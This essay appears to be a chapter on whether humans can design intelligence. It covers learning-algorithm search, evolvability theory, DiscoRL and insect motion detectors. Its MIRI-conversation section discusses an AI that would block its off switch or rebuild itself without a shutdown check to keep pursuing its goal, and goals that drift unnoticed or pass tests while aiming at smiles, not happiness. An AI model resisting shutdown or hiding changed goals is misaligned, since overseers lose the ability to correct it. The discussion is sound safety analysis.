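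Byrnes saw no conflict between Sutton's essay and his own view. He read Sutton as warning against writing down facts about the world, such as that tires are black or that the queen is a valuable chess piece. In his reading, people should still write the algorithms that learn such facts, and every success in the essay came from a learning algorithm that people had written. The 1997 chess program is a partial exception, because it made little use of learning, though people did write its search procedure. Sutton advised building in only the methods that can discover the world's complexity, and he noted that modern vision networks still have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

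Sutton's essay supports Byrnes less on the question of how long people will keep writing the learner. Sutton attributed his pattern to computation getting steadily cheaper. A learning algorithm that is too expensive to test a million times today may be cheap enough later, and by Byrnes's own rule it would then be a better candidate for automated search. The rule's other condition, that learning algorithms are simple enough for people to write, doesn't depend on the price of computation, but it is an assumption about algorithms that nobody has found yet.

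### How much a designer must supply

A designer who leaves the solution to a learner still has to supply the learner, a goal, and something to learn from. Byrnes divides the brain in a similar way. One part, centred on the neocortex (the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain), learns a model of the world and chooses actions that lead to reward. Other parts calculate the reward. He expected engineers to design something like the first part and largely ignore the others, because a machine doesn't need instincts about heart rate or large spiders. They would write their own reward functions and improve them by trial and error.

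Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) defended a strong version of the idea that the cortex is a general learner. It argued that people learn all their significant mental procedures, and that only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small set of simple circuits are innate. Some of the best evidence comes from newborn ferrets. When researchers redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. This suggests that what a patch of cortex does depends heavily on its input. But these cells were arranged in a less orderly way than those in a normal visual cortex, so the patch was not blank to begin with.

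The neuroscientist Anthony Zador took nearly the opposite view in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). He argued that most animal behaviour comes from evolved brain wiring, not from clever learning within a lifetime, and that the genome encodes this wiring as rules for growing a brain. A foal can stand within hours of birth, and a spider hunts without being taught. If Zador is right, an engineer who writes only a general learner leaves out much of what natural selection contributed, and will have to make up for it with more training or better built-in structure.

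The size of the genome limits how much could be innate. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so each carries at most 2 bits:

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 775 \text{ megabytes.}$$

Byrnes estimated that the neocortex has more than 100 trillion ($10^{14}$) synapses. Recording one independent yes-or-no fact about each would take $10^{14}$ bits, about 16,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome therefore can't contain a list of an adult's synapses, and Byrnes concluded that people learn almost all of their knowledge.

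Byrnes later corrected the argument, because the number of synapses does not measure stored information. A hundred trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none. A short rule can also generate a very elaborate structure, so a small genome can specify a lot of innate wiring as long as the wiring follows rules. Byrnes thought his conclusion held even under very conservative assumptions, and it clearly does for facts such as the words of a language.

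The bound is much weaker evidence of how simple the learner is. At 3,000 characters a page, 775 megabytes would fill about 260,000 pages. If only a tenth of the genome mattered for building the brain, that would still be 26,000 pages. Byrnes guessed that the neocortex has dozens to hundreds of regions, and that hundreds or low thousands of bits might be enough to specify how to connect and tune them, which is less than one page. He stressed that he did not really know. Given only the genome's size, the designer's task could lie anywhere between these figures.

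### What selection can reach, a learner can reach

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant modeled the relation between selection and learning mathematically in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, each condition an organism meets consists of $n$ yes-or-no facts, and the organism either responds, for example by making a protein, or doesn't. An ideal function gives the best choice for every condition. The organism's performance is the probability that it chooses correctly minus the probability that it chooses wrongly, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

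Each generation produces a limited number of mutants, and each mutant's performance is estimated from a limited number of experiences. If some mutants are noticeably better than the current organism, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that is about as good may replace it. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process gets close to perfect performance for every function in the class, from any starting point. The numbers of generations, mutants and experiences needed must also grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$ and of the accuracy required.

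Suppose an organism should respond only when facts A and B are both true, and all combinations of facts are equally common. An organism that always responds is right a quarter of the time, so it scores $1/4 - 3/4 = -0.5$. A mutant that responds whenever A is true is wrong only when A is true and B is false, so it scores $3/4 - 1/4 = 0.5$. A second mutation that makes the response require B as well raises the score to 1. Valiant proved that, when all combinations are equally common, selection can find any rule that joins facts with "and", however many facts it includes.

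Selection fails if the ideal is to respond when an odd number of particular facts, say A, B and C, are true. An organism that uses only A and B is right exactly half the time and scores 0, the same score as one that uses an irrelevant fact D, so the scores don't show that the first is closer to the answer. A designed learner can do better if it sees examples with the correct responses. Each example gives an equation about which facts matter, and slightly more than $n$ examples are usually enough to solve for them.

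In this model, a designed learner can therefore reach everything that selection can reach, and some things that it can't. It can match selection because a program can estimate the performance of each mutant and choose among them just as selection does. In *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008), Vitaly Feldman showed that the learners exactly as powerful as selection are those that learn only by testing rules. Each test estimates, within some margin of error, how well a rule agrees with the ideal on average. Any efficient learner of this kind can be turned into an evolving system in Valiant's sense, and vice versa.

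These theorems give Byrnes's view limited support. A learner that matches selection by imitating it saves no computation, and a fixed power of $n$ can still be impractically large, so simulating evolution would still take an enormous amount of computation. The learner also needs feedback as good as the organism's, or better in the odd-number example, where somebody has to supply correct answers. Valiant's ideal function is fixed, but the best behaviour for a real animal changes as its rivals and prey evolve. Feldman's conversion requires mutations that carry out the bookkeeping of a learning algorithm, and real mutations may not work that way. Nobody has shown that general intelligence belongs to an evolvable class in Valiant's sense, or that people could find an efficient learner for it.

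### Learning algorithms that nobody wrote

In 2021 Byrnes claimed that people, not automated search, had invented and programmed every learning algorithm his readers had heard of. Commenters pointed to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, as a counterexample. Its weights don't change while people use it, but it often does a task better if its input includes a few worked examples. Nobody wrote the procedure that uses those examples. Gradient descent produced it while training the network to predict text.

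Byrnes added a caveat to his essay, but didn't think this was the kind of learning AGI needs. GPT-3 can hold what it picks up from its input only in activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs. He compared this to seeing a banana hat for the first time, which you understand at once by combining what you know about bananas and hats. But you can't learn linear algebra without changing your synapses. A commenter suggested that a machine could store new knowledge in an external memory. Byrnes replied that notes become harder to use as they pile up, because nothing organises them the way a brain organises what it has learned. By this point the two were arguing about how far such learning can go rather than whether a search had produced it.

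Researchers had also deliberately used search to find learning algorithms. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an update rule trained on toy problems. Training produced an alternative to value functions, the estimates of future reward on which many human-written algorithms rely, and the rule worked to some extent on Atari games that were not used in training. So Byrnes's claim was already too strong when he made it in 2021, though he had allowed for exceptions and thought it telling that none had produced state-of-the-art results.

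Commenters also raised *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021), which describes a search over formulas for the error that a reinforcement learner tries to reduce. Starting from nothing, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each prediction of future reward using the next reward and the next prediction. Byrnes was unimpressed and saw this as tuning within a human design, because the researchers had chosen a language of formulas that could express known methods, and people had written all the code around the formula. The researchers could also read the winning formula and explain why it made sense.

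That reply is harder to make about DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, equations written by people determine how an agent (the program that learns to play) changes after each experience. DiscoRL replaces the central equations with a second neural network, the meta-network. This meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets, and the agent adjusts its outputs towards them. Many agents learn from it in parallel, each in its own game, while gradient descent adjusts the meta-network's weights to improve the agents' performance. Afterwards the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

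The agents also make predictions to which the researchers assigned no meaning, and the meta-network learns how to use them. Later analysis showed that some of these predictions anticipated large rewards, and others how random the agent's future choices would be. The first version, Disco57, learned from a standard set of 57 Atari games and then trained agents on two other collections of games without further adjustment. Disco103 learned from all three collections. Oh and colleagues tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They reported that the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing algorithms across a range of benchmarks, and that adding more varied and complex games to the discovery process improved the rules.

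A small later experiment gives some idea of how far this carries over. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared Disco103 with DQN, a well-known algorithm that people wrote. The agents were small networks that received short lists of numbers, whereas DiscoRL had used larger networks that looked at images. Each algorithm trained five agents per task, with the following average final scores (higher is better):

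| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 won on two tasks out of six, and on Seaquest the difference was small compared with the spread between agents. This doesn't contradict the *Nature* results, because the conditions were so different, but it suggests that the rule is not better everywhere. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) also raises doubt about whether a rule discovered with agents playing alone still works beside a teammate that is also learning.

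DiscoRL makes Byrnes's remark about state-of-the-art results out of date. Its rule is a neural network, so people cannot read it the way they can read the formula Co-Reyes and colleagues found. But people still designed the agents, the procedure for adjusting their weights and the form a rule could take, and the games came with scores that defined success. The amount of computation required also remains a serious limit. According to Gaspard, discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores, and this was for learners evaluated in video games. Gaspard's own rule, which learned from sixteen artificial games with much less computation, improved on its random starting point in all 26 test games but lost to DQN in most of them. No comparable search has yet had to wait months for each candidate to learn about the world, which was the case Byrnes had in mind.

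Language models offer another way to search. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), they propose changes to the code of a reinforcement learning algorithm, including its objective and how it processes observations. The system tests candidates in stages to avoid a full training run for each. The testing took about 87 hours of GPU time (a GPU is the type of chip that usually trains neural networks), roughly a fifteenth of the estimated time for testing every candidate in full. Staged testing weakens Byrnes's argument from slow trials wherever a learner's early performance predicts its later performance. The search also works on code, which a person is more likely to be able to read than the weights of a meta-network.

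### Byrnes's position in 2026

Byrnes still expects people to reach AGI by reverse engineering or reinventing the way the brain learns. In an interview with Liron Shapira on the podcast Doom Debates in early 2026, he said that language models get most of their ability from imitation. They learn what people tend to write in a given situation and then produce it. He thought human ability comes from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world. He granted that training after the imitation stage complicates this account, but thought the account was basically right.

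Byrnes has changed his mind about how to describe the limits of language models. In 2025, Shapira's summary of his view in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* was that they would plateau before becoming truly dangerous. Byrnes now considers "plateau" the wrong word, since the models may keep improving in many ways without ever matching people in others. He also admitted that if he had been forced to guess earlier, he would have underestimated what they can now do.

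Byrnes considers the shortcoming he saw in GPT-3 permanent. People invented language, science and technology over thousands of years with no outside source of knowledge, each idea building on earlier ones. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models in a sealed virtual world could do the same, because new ideas would have to stay in their context (the text they are currently working with) and could not enter their weights. Nobody can run that experiment, but he suggested a more practical test of whether a coding model could use a strange programming language as well as the person who had spent a year inventing it in private. He guessed that it could not, but was not certain.

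Shapira asked whether engineers could fix the problem by having the model take notes and retraining it every few days. Byrnes doesn't think current methods of this kind can keep adding sound new knowledge indefinitely. If someone found a method that could, he would expect the resulting system to be more ruthless and to behave less like today's language models. If people had designed that method, the system would also fit his 2021 account of AGI, because its learning algorithm would keep running while it was in use.

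Sutton is working on the same problem. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. He argues that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. He estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. Byrnes, by contrast, fears the arrival of powerful agents that learn continuously.

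## The view that stable self-modifying minds are a harder kind of problem

An agent that learns continuously changes its weights, but usually not the learning algorithm that people wrote for it. A more capable system might also rewrite that algorithm, the code that sets its goals, and the code that decides which rewrites to accept. Stable self-modification means doing this repeatedly without losing those goals or becoming unreliable. Yudkowsky believed that people can design complex things much faster than natural selection, but he thought this problem needed a kind of care that solving vision did not.

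He defended that view on 27 October 2013 in a conversation with four other people. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Luke Muehlhauser directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked on making advanced AI safe. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements that all five had approved. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), so its wording isn't always the speakers' own.

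### Impossible, incomprehensible or too slow

People who say something is beyond human design ability may mean that nothing like it could exist, that nobody could ever understand how to build it, or that nobody could build it in the time available.

Some machines are impossible. No program can shorten every file without losing information, because there are $2^n$ files of $n$ bits and only $2^n - 1$ shorter ones. At least two files would have to shrink to the same result, and nobody could tell which one to restore. Evolution shows that vision is possible, since animals see. It would show the same for stable self-modifying minds only if natural selection had produced one. But nobody in the 2013 conversation argued that such minds are impossible. Yudkowsky had worked on a difficulty arising from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that obstructs one way of proving a self-modification safe, but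 he said that the eventual theory of AI might never run into it.

A solution could be possible but still too hard for human minds to understand. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) argued that any evolved species should have such limits. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expected mental abilities to come with limits for the same reason. A rat can't learn a maze based on prime numbers, however long it trains, because it lacks the concept of a prime. Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them, though a mystery for one species may be easy for another.

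The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), called this limitation cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't conceive of electrons. McGinn thought people were closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, although he was sure that the property exists and is natural. One of his reasons was that a full theory of consciousness would also explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. He thought nobody could grasp such a theory without grasping what the experience is like, which people apparently can't do.

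He admitted that a long history of failure doesn't prove closure. John Locke thought the true science of matter was beyond human reach, and Locke now seems to have been wrong. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry objected that people might be able to state a correct theory without finding it intuitive. Chomsky's own account of physics contains an example. Newton considered it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, and later physicists did not make this any easier to conceive. They settled for theories that people could understand and use. Chomsky thinks this lowered science's goals, but an engineer can use such a theory to put a satellite into orbit.

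People could obtain a solution even to a true mystery. As Chomsky pointed out, people lack the mental abilities that ants and bees use to navigate but can sometimes navigate as well with instruments. A search can also find a system that nobody understands. Closure would still rule out design, because a builder who can't form the relevant concepts can't explain what the parts contribute. But McGinn's reasons for closure were about consciousness, and neither he nor Chomsky gave a reason to think that people can't form the concepts needed for stable self-modification.

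Yudkowsky's own doubts were about whether people would have enough time. He said people could do almost anything in 200 years, and joked that they could even build a superintelligence that did not believe in the number 17. He was discussing an AI that answers questions without having any goals, which he expected to take 50 years longer to build than a safe AI with goals. Amodei asked whether he meant only that something easier would come first, and he more or less agreed. According to MIRI's record, he also feared that AI development would be faster and harder to control than people would like, which might leave them no time to make AI safe once they had better tools. Muehlhauser thought that the quickest route to AGI was probably a huge patchwork of machine learning and other algorithms, very unlike a system built for safety from the start.

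### Why a changed goal is harder to notice than a wrong belief

Engineers already build visual systems without knowing exactly how those systems classify things, and Amodei doubted that including one would make an AI dangerous. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine that Google sold a vision module about as good as the human visual cortex, and that customers used it to fly planes and guide robots. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put this into a safe AI, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the module only supplied beliefs about the world. He would have been much more nervous about a soup of mutating programs, or about a module that controlled the AI's own thinking. He also thought an AI could accept proofs from any source if it could check them, unless the source was a hostile superintelligence that could break out of its confinement.

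Yudkowsky could tolerate opaque perception because, in his phrase, "reality bites back" when beliefs are wrong. An AI that thinks things fall upwards will make predictions that fail, and the parts of it that still work can detect the errors. If the AI is too damaged to learn from its mistakes, it is useless rather than dangerous.

Reality doesn't correct goals in this way. Suppose a household robot values clean floors and unbroken vases, and a faulty rewrite deletes the part about vases. The robot still predicts correctly that bumping the table will break a vase, but it no longer treats this as a reason to slow down. No failed prediction will reveal the deletion. Yudkowsky made this point about a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. If 10% of the formula changes, nothing in the other 90% shows that the change was a mistake.

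This argument depends on a fairly sharp division between beliefs and goals. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai asked why people think that beliefs can be right or wrong but values can't, or at least not to the same degree. Steinhardt suggested that if an AI had to work out from evidence what it should care about, a wrong goal would be much like any other wrong belief. Yudkowsky agreed that evidence could then change the AI's goals, but only if programmers had written an explicit rule for deriving goals from facts, which he called a meta-utility function. Observing the world would not correct a mistake in that rule. He expected the rule to be about 10% of the work on safe AI, with the other 90% going into building everything else so that the rule kept working while the AI improved itself.

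Every rewrite is another chance to damage the goals permanently. If each one does so with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the goals survive $n$ rewrites is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at one in 1,000, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, $p$ has to be about one in 100,000. Yudkowsky wanted to stop the risk from accumulating like this. The AI would still reason about the world using probabilities, but the core of its self-modification would be as reliable as checking a proof. The proofs would be about the AI's own reasoning, not its surroundings, which are too uncertain for that. He compared this to chip design, where engineers increasingly prove that circuits are correct instead of relying on tests.

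The formula assumes that nobody repairs the damage. If programmers could recognise a changed goal and restore the old one, a single bad rewrite would not be critical. Testing might also lower $p$, but Yudkowsky thought tests were a poor guide to what an AI would do after it had become much more capable. He fully trusted that after 1,000 independent draws from the same mixture without a failure, the next draw had less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing (1/1,002 if all failure rates were equally likely to begin with). But this reasoning does not extend to a superintelligence acting in the world, because that is not another draw from the mixture its programmers tested.

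His example was an AI meant to make people happy. At first it can do this only by making them smile, and it passes every test. Later it becomes able to produce smiling faces directly and covers everything with them. The AI always knew the difference between a smile and happiness, but its testers hadn't realized that its goal was smiles all along.

### What Steinhardt and Amodei replied

Steinhardt answered that conditions change constantly, long before anything becomes superintelligent. For example, Google might move its website to a new address. An AI that failed whenever its surroundings changed would therefore never become powerful enough to be dangerous, he argued. He thought brains survive change because no small part of them makes the decisions alone, so they keep working when one part stops. He thought a system built like that would be unlikely to choose well 10,000 times and then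 do something terrible. Yudkowsky replied that brains do go wrong outside the conditions they evolved for, such as when people have access to high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt said they don't go that badly wrong.

Amodei wondered why programmers would give such a crude goal to the smiling-face AI, which would need a detailed model of what makes people happy in order to make them smile. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers didn't know what its goal was. Amodei also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might first make some basic mistake about how the world works, because safety and competence would be correlated. Yudkowsky accepted the correlation but thought it ran in one direction, because a safe AI has to work but a working AI can still be unsafe.

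The robustness argument is strong for any ability that an AI needs to succeed, including the ability to cope with new surroundings. It is weaker for goals, because the robot that has stopped caring about vases may navigate as well as ever. But the people who live with it will notice the broken vases. As long as people can notice when an AI does something they dislike, and can change the AI, they can correct its goals roughly as the world corrects its beliefs. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest when people can no longer do this because they can't tell what the AI is planning or can't stop it.

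They also disagreed about what kind of assurance was possible. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logic-based approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Muehlhauser compared safe AI to a robot sent to Mars, whose engineers test some parts, prove things about others and install backup hardware. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because a Mars rover works in an unusually restricted environment. He thought the builders of a system for more complicated settings couldn't rely entirely on proofs. Muehlhauser pointed out that the rover's builders don't rely entirely on proofs either.

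The disagreement was smaller than it sounds. Yudkowsky said he would happily accept a statistical guarantee that an AI was 99.999% likely to behave well, but he didn't believe testing could justify even 90%. A guarantee for new conditions would need a reason to think behaviour in the old ones carries over, and neither of them offered a way to provide one. Steinhardt thought the group roughly agreed on how hard safe AI would be.

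Amodei put more weight on the order of development. He expected engineers to have many pieces of an advanced AI before they had the whole, and to be able to test each piece as much as they liked. An AI with an opaque vision module might come to understand the module's limits and build others like it. Programmers already built software with the help of tools such as compilers and Coq, a program that helps people write and check proofs. Karnofsky went further and said the chance of making AI safe without much better tools was basically zero. He therefore thought the problem was at least as hard as Yudkowsky did, but drew the opposite conclusion about when to work on it.

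Yudkowsky agreed that someone could take pieces out of an existing system and use them in a safe one, but he doubted that anyone could add safety to the whole system afterwards. An exchange about an off switch shows why testing the pieces might not be enough. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could modify itself and would still let people shut it down. Steinhardt proposed running any program with an extra check that reads an input every thousand steps and stops the program if the input is 1. This would work for ordinary software, but Yudkowsky objected that the check was a feature of the machine, not of the mind running on it, and that the mind could build itself a new machine without the check.

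Steinhardt then proposed an AI that pursues its goal as well as it can while always keeping the check. Yudkowsky pointed out that it would still put a hand in front of the switch when somebody reached for it, since being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goal. Steinhardt agreed. He thought this harder version depended on other unsolved problems, such as how an AI should reason about itself as part of its environment, and that people should work on those first. Such a switch could pass every test and still be useless, because the failure comes from what the rest of the system is free to do.

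Steinhardt also thought self-modification was only one of several useful ways to think about AI, and he rejected the idea that an advanced AI would maximise a utility function. Yudkowsky thought it fairly unlikely, but possible, that self-improvement would be the wrong approach. If people build very capable AI that never rewrites its own core, most of the argument about accumulating damage won't apply to it, though its tests could still fail to cover new conditions.

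### Whether evolution has produced an example

Human stability may owe a lot to people's inability to change the parts of their minds that would be most dangerous to alter, which would make people a poor counterexample to Yudkowsky's pessimism. They learn languages, change careers and lose their religion, and most of them remain recognisably themselves, but they can't redesign the mechanisms through which learning changes the brain. They can't even observe those mechanisms, which leaves them unable to rewrite them. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, noted that you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus (the part of the brain that forms such memories) storing it. In 2013 he put people at about 2 on a scale of self-modification that runs from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligent machine.

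People who want to change themselves often have to change their surroundings instead. In the forum discussion *Aren't you just neglecting that humans can't self-modify much?*, a commenter described people who can't just resolve to stop smoking and have to find some way to prevent their future selves from doing it. Such smokers already have two conflicting sets of wishes, and preventing future smoking may protect one set without changing either.

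It is also hard to tell how stable a person's goals are. A commenter on *We don't know our own values, but reward bridges the is-ought* used a distinction from decision theory, in which expected utility, the value you expect from an option, changes as you learn about the world, while the underlying utility doesn't. A smoker who quits after reading about lung cancer may have wanted a long life all along. Someone who becomes addicted to a drug may understand the world as well as before but want something new. The second case looks like the failure Yudkowsky feared, but an observer may struggle to tell learning from a real change of goals. Another commenter there thought that people tend to mistake how they are today for how they have always been, so asking them may not help.

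Cultures can rewrite more of themselves than individuals can. Science has changed its methods and standards many times. In Chomsky's account, Galileo and his contemporaries wanted to explain the world as a machine whose parts push on one another. After Newton, scientists gradually stopped asking for such explanations and accepted theories that predicted well. The historian Friedrich Lange observed in the nineteenth century that people had become so used to the idea of forces that they no longer found it difficult. Physicists' beliefs improved enormously during this time, while one of their goals disappeared with little notice. Most physicists would call that progress, and it may well have been, but experiments could not show whether the old goal was worth keeping. A culture is also a poor model for a single mind, because it contains many people who can object to a change or refuse to adopt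 it.

A lineage, whose genome changes in every generation, is the closest thing in nature to a system that edits its own code. Lineages have kept eyes working through hundreds of millions of years of such changes. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper explains part of the reason with a simplified example. If an eye needed five independent genes and each were present in 20% of a population, only one animal in 3,125 ($5^5$) would have a complete eye. Complex machinery can therefore work reliably only when nearly every member of the species has the genes for it, and selection keeps those genes common by removing animals in which the machinery fails.

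A lineage can survive this method because it has many members. If a mutation blinds one animal in a thousand, the others carry on. A mind that rewrites itself is a single individual, but it could make copies, try the change on them and discard the ones that go wrong. That is a reasonable way to protect an ability such as eyesight, but protecting its goals this way would require a test that detects when a copy wants the wrong things, and Yudkowsky thought nobody had one.

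Lineages don't preserve the goals of their members. Dogs descend from wolves and want different things. Selection keeps whatever helps organisms reproduce, but Yudkowsky stressed in *Thou Art Godshatter* that it never made reproduction itself their goal. It gave them separate drives, such as a taste for fatty food, that usually led to more offspring in the past. Once people were intelligent enough to change their circumstances, for example by inventing condoms, their desires stopped reliably leading to reproduction.

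Evolution has produced minds that learn, cultures that revise their own standards, and lineages that survive constant genetic change, but as far as anyone knows, it has not produced a mind that repeatedly rewrites its own workings while keeping its goals.

### How far the argument from vision reaches

Eyes are evidence that a machine can see. A self-modifying mind would need perception and learning, and animals have both, which is evidence that a machine could too. Yudkowsky's willingness to use an opaque vision module suggests that people might not need to understand all of these parts. Animals provide no such evidence for the procedure that decides which rewrites of itself are safe, because no animal is known to have one.

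The lack of an evolved example is only weak evidence that the procedure is hard to design. Natural selection builds complex machinery through steps that are each useful when they arise, and an animal that could alter its own neurons without a safe way of choosing the alterations would probably damage itself. A designer can plan several parts together and install them as a single upgrade, as Yudkowsky argued in 2002. People have also built many things that never evolved.

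Engineers can also improve a vision system without much understanding of how it works. They can show it millions of pictures, count its mistakes and keep the version that makes the fewest. With goals, they can count only the mistakes they recognise in the situations they have tried, so a search for stable self-modification could select minds that merely look stable during the search. Meeting the performance standard in tests would therefore be weaker evidence of robustness than it is for vision, and the builders would need more of an explanation before they could rely on the result.

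How much harder the problem is depends on whether people can inspect an AI's goals directly. Amodei suspected that the disagreement centred on this question, and Yudkowsky said that if safe AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because AI was easier to make transparent. He wasn't hopeful, because he thought researchers look for algorithms that work, try to explain them afterwards, and use them anyway if the explanation proves too hard. Steinhardt thought that getting a system to work and understanding it were more closely linked, since people have to debug a system to get it working, and debugging requires them to learn something about what is happening inside it.

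## Early vision: algorithms people derived by understanding the problem

Early vision, the stage that extracts motion, depth and edges from patterns of light, provides some of the best evidence that people can design solutions by understanding the problem. For each of these tasks, researchers have written an algorithm that takes only a line or two of mathematics, and they can explain what every part of it does. Some of these algorithms drew more on animal vision than others.

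### A motion detector made of two receptors

A single light receptor can't detect which way something is moving. When a bright edge passes over it, the light increases whether the edge came from the left or the right. A motion detector therefore needs at least two receptors, and it has to process their signals differently, because otherwise swapping left and right wouldn't change its output. It also has to do more than add the signals, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and each receptor's average brightness is the same for both directions of motion.

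In the 1950s the biologist Bernhard Hassenstein and the physicist Werner Reichardt described a simple circuit that meets these conditions. It delays the signal from the left receptor and multiplies it by the current signal from the right one. If a bright spot moves rightwards and takes about as long as the delay to travel between the receptors, the two signals coincide and their product is large. If the spot moves leftwards, the signals don't coincide and the product is small. A mirror-image circuit delays the right receptor's signal instead, and the detector subtracts this circuit's product from the first one's. The result is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion. It is zero when the whole scene brightens at once, because both circuits then produce the same result.

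Hassenstein and Reichardt arrived at this circuit by studying a beetle. They held it in the air and let it grip a light straw globe of branching paths, so that it kept "walking" and had to choose left or right at every fork. When one place near the beetle brightened and then the place next to it brightened, the beetle turned in the direction of the sequence. It did the same when both places darkened in turn. But when one brightened and the other darkened, in either order, it turned the opposite way. Multiplication has the same pattern of signs, since two numbers with the same sign have a positive product and two with opposite signs have a negative one.

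The circuit makes predictions that nobody would guess from the beetle's behaviour. Suppose a pattern of stripes moves past two receptors separated by an angle $\Delta\varphi$. Let $\lambda$ be the width of one dark and one light stripe together, and let $f$ be the number of such cycles that pass a receptor each second, which is the speed divided by $\lambda$. The delay is a low-pass filter with time constant $\tau$, meaning that its output follows the input sluggishly and smooths out rapid changes. The detector's average response is then proportional to

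$$R = \frac{2\pi f\tau}{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2}\;\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,\Delta\varphi}{\lambda}\right).$$

The first factor depends only on $f$. It is small for slow patterns, because the delay is a tiny part of a cycle, and small for fast ones, because the filter smooths them away. It is largest when $2\pi f\tau = 1$, which for a 50-millisecond filter means $f = 1/(2\pi \times 0.05)$, or about 3.2 cycles per second, whatever the width of the stripes. The factor is 0.5 at that frequency and about 0.29 at 1 or 10 cycles per second.

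A detector like this prefers a certain number of stripes per second, not a certain speed. The following figures are for receptors 5° apart:

| Width of one cycle | Speed at 3.2 cycles per second | Response at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40° | 127° per second | 0.35 |
| 20° | 64° per second | 0.50 |
| 10° | 32° per second | 0 |
| 7.5° | 24° per second | −0.43 |

The negative number in the last row means the detector signals the wrong direction. When the cycle is 7.5° wide and the pattern moves right, a bright stripe passes the right receptor, and after only 2.5° of further movement the stripe behind it passes the left one. The circuit responds as if a single stripe had moved left. Wheels in films appear to turn backwards for a similar reason. In a real eye the error is smaller because each receptor collects light from a range of directions, which blurs fine stripes.

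### Flies, blowflies and thrips

Flies have large nerve cells that pool the signals of many local motion detectors, and the responses of these cells match the first prediction. *Neuronal representation of visual motion and orientation in the fly medulla* describes how their preferred speed shifts with the width of the stripes while their preferred number of cycles per second stays the same. In blowflies, the cells respond most strongly at 2 to 5 cycles per second during steady motion and at 10 to 20 just after the motion starts. A filter with one fixed time constant cannot explain this difference.

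Urca and Lehmann (2026), in *Miniature brain encodes optomotor response behavior in tiny thrips*, tested the prediction on thrips, insects about a millimetre long with some 10,000 brain cells, a twentieth as many as a fruit fly has. Each eye has only 60 facets, about 18° apart. When a striped drum turns around them, thrips walk in circles to follow it. When the stripe pattern repeated every 45°, 60°, 90° or 120°, they turned most strongly at drum speeds of roughly 150°, 215°, 296° and 419° per second, respectively. Dividing each speed by the width of one repeat gives between 3.3 and 3.6 repeats per second.

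Urca and Lehmann then fitted the detector's equation to the behaviour and obtained a time constant of 41 milliseconds, close to the 45 that the formula gives for a peak at 3.5 cycles per second. The equation also predicts the strongest response when a cycle is four times as wide as the angle between facets, or about 71°. The measured response levelled off at about 60°. The equation matched the behaviour less well for fine stripes, where its output swings up and down but the thrips responded weakly. Their facets are between 7° and 30° apart, depending on the part of the eye, so the detectors would not all reverse at the same stripe width, and the errors may partly cancel.

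An insect that judged speed from these detectors would often be wrong. According to *Spatial vision in insects is facilitated by shaping the dynamics*, the cells that pool the detectors respond more as speed increases up to a point, then less, so two different speeds can produce the same response. Natural scenes reduce the response's dependence on pattern because they contain stripes and patches of many sizes. Flies and bees also seem to adjust their flight to keep the speeds they see in the range where faster motion produces a stronger response. The algorithm therefore works well partly because of how the animal behaves, which an engineer who copied only the circuit would miss.

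### What the wiring diagram confirmed and corrected

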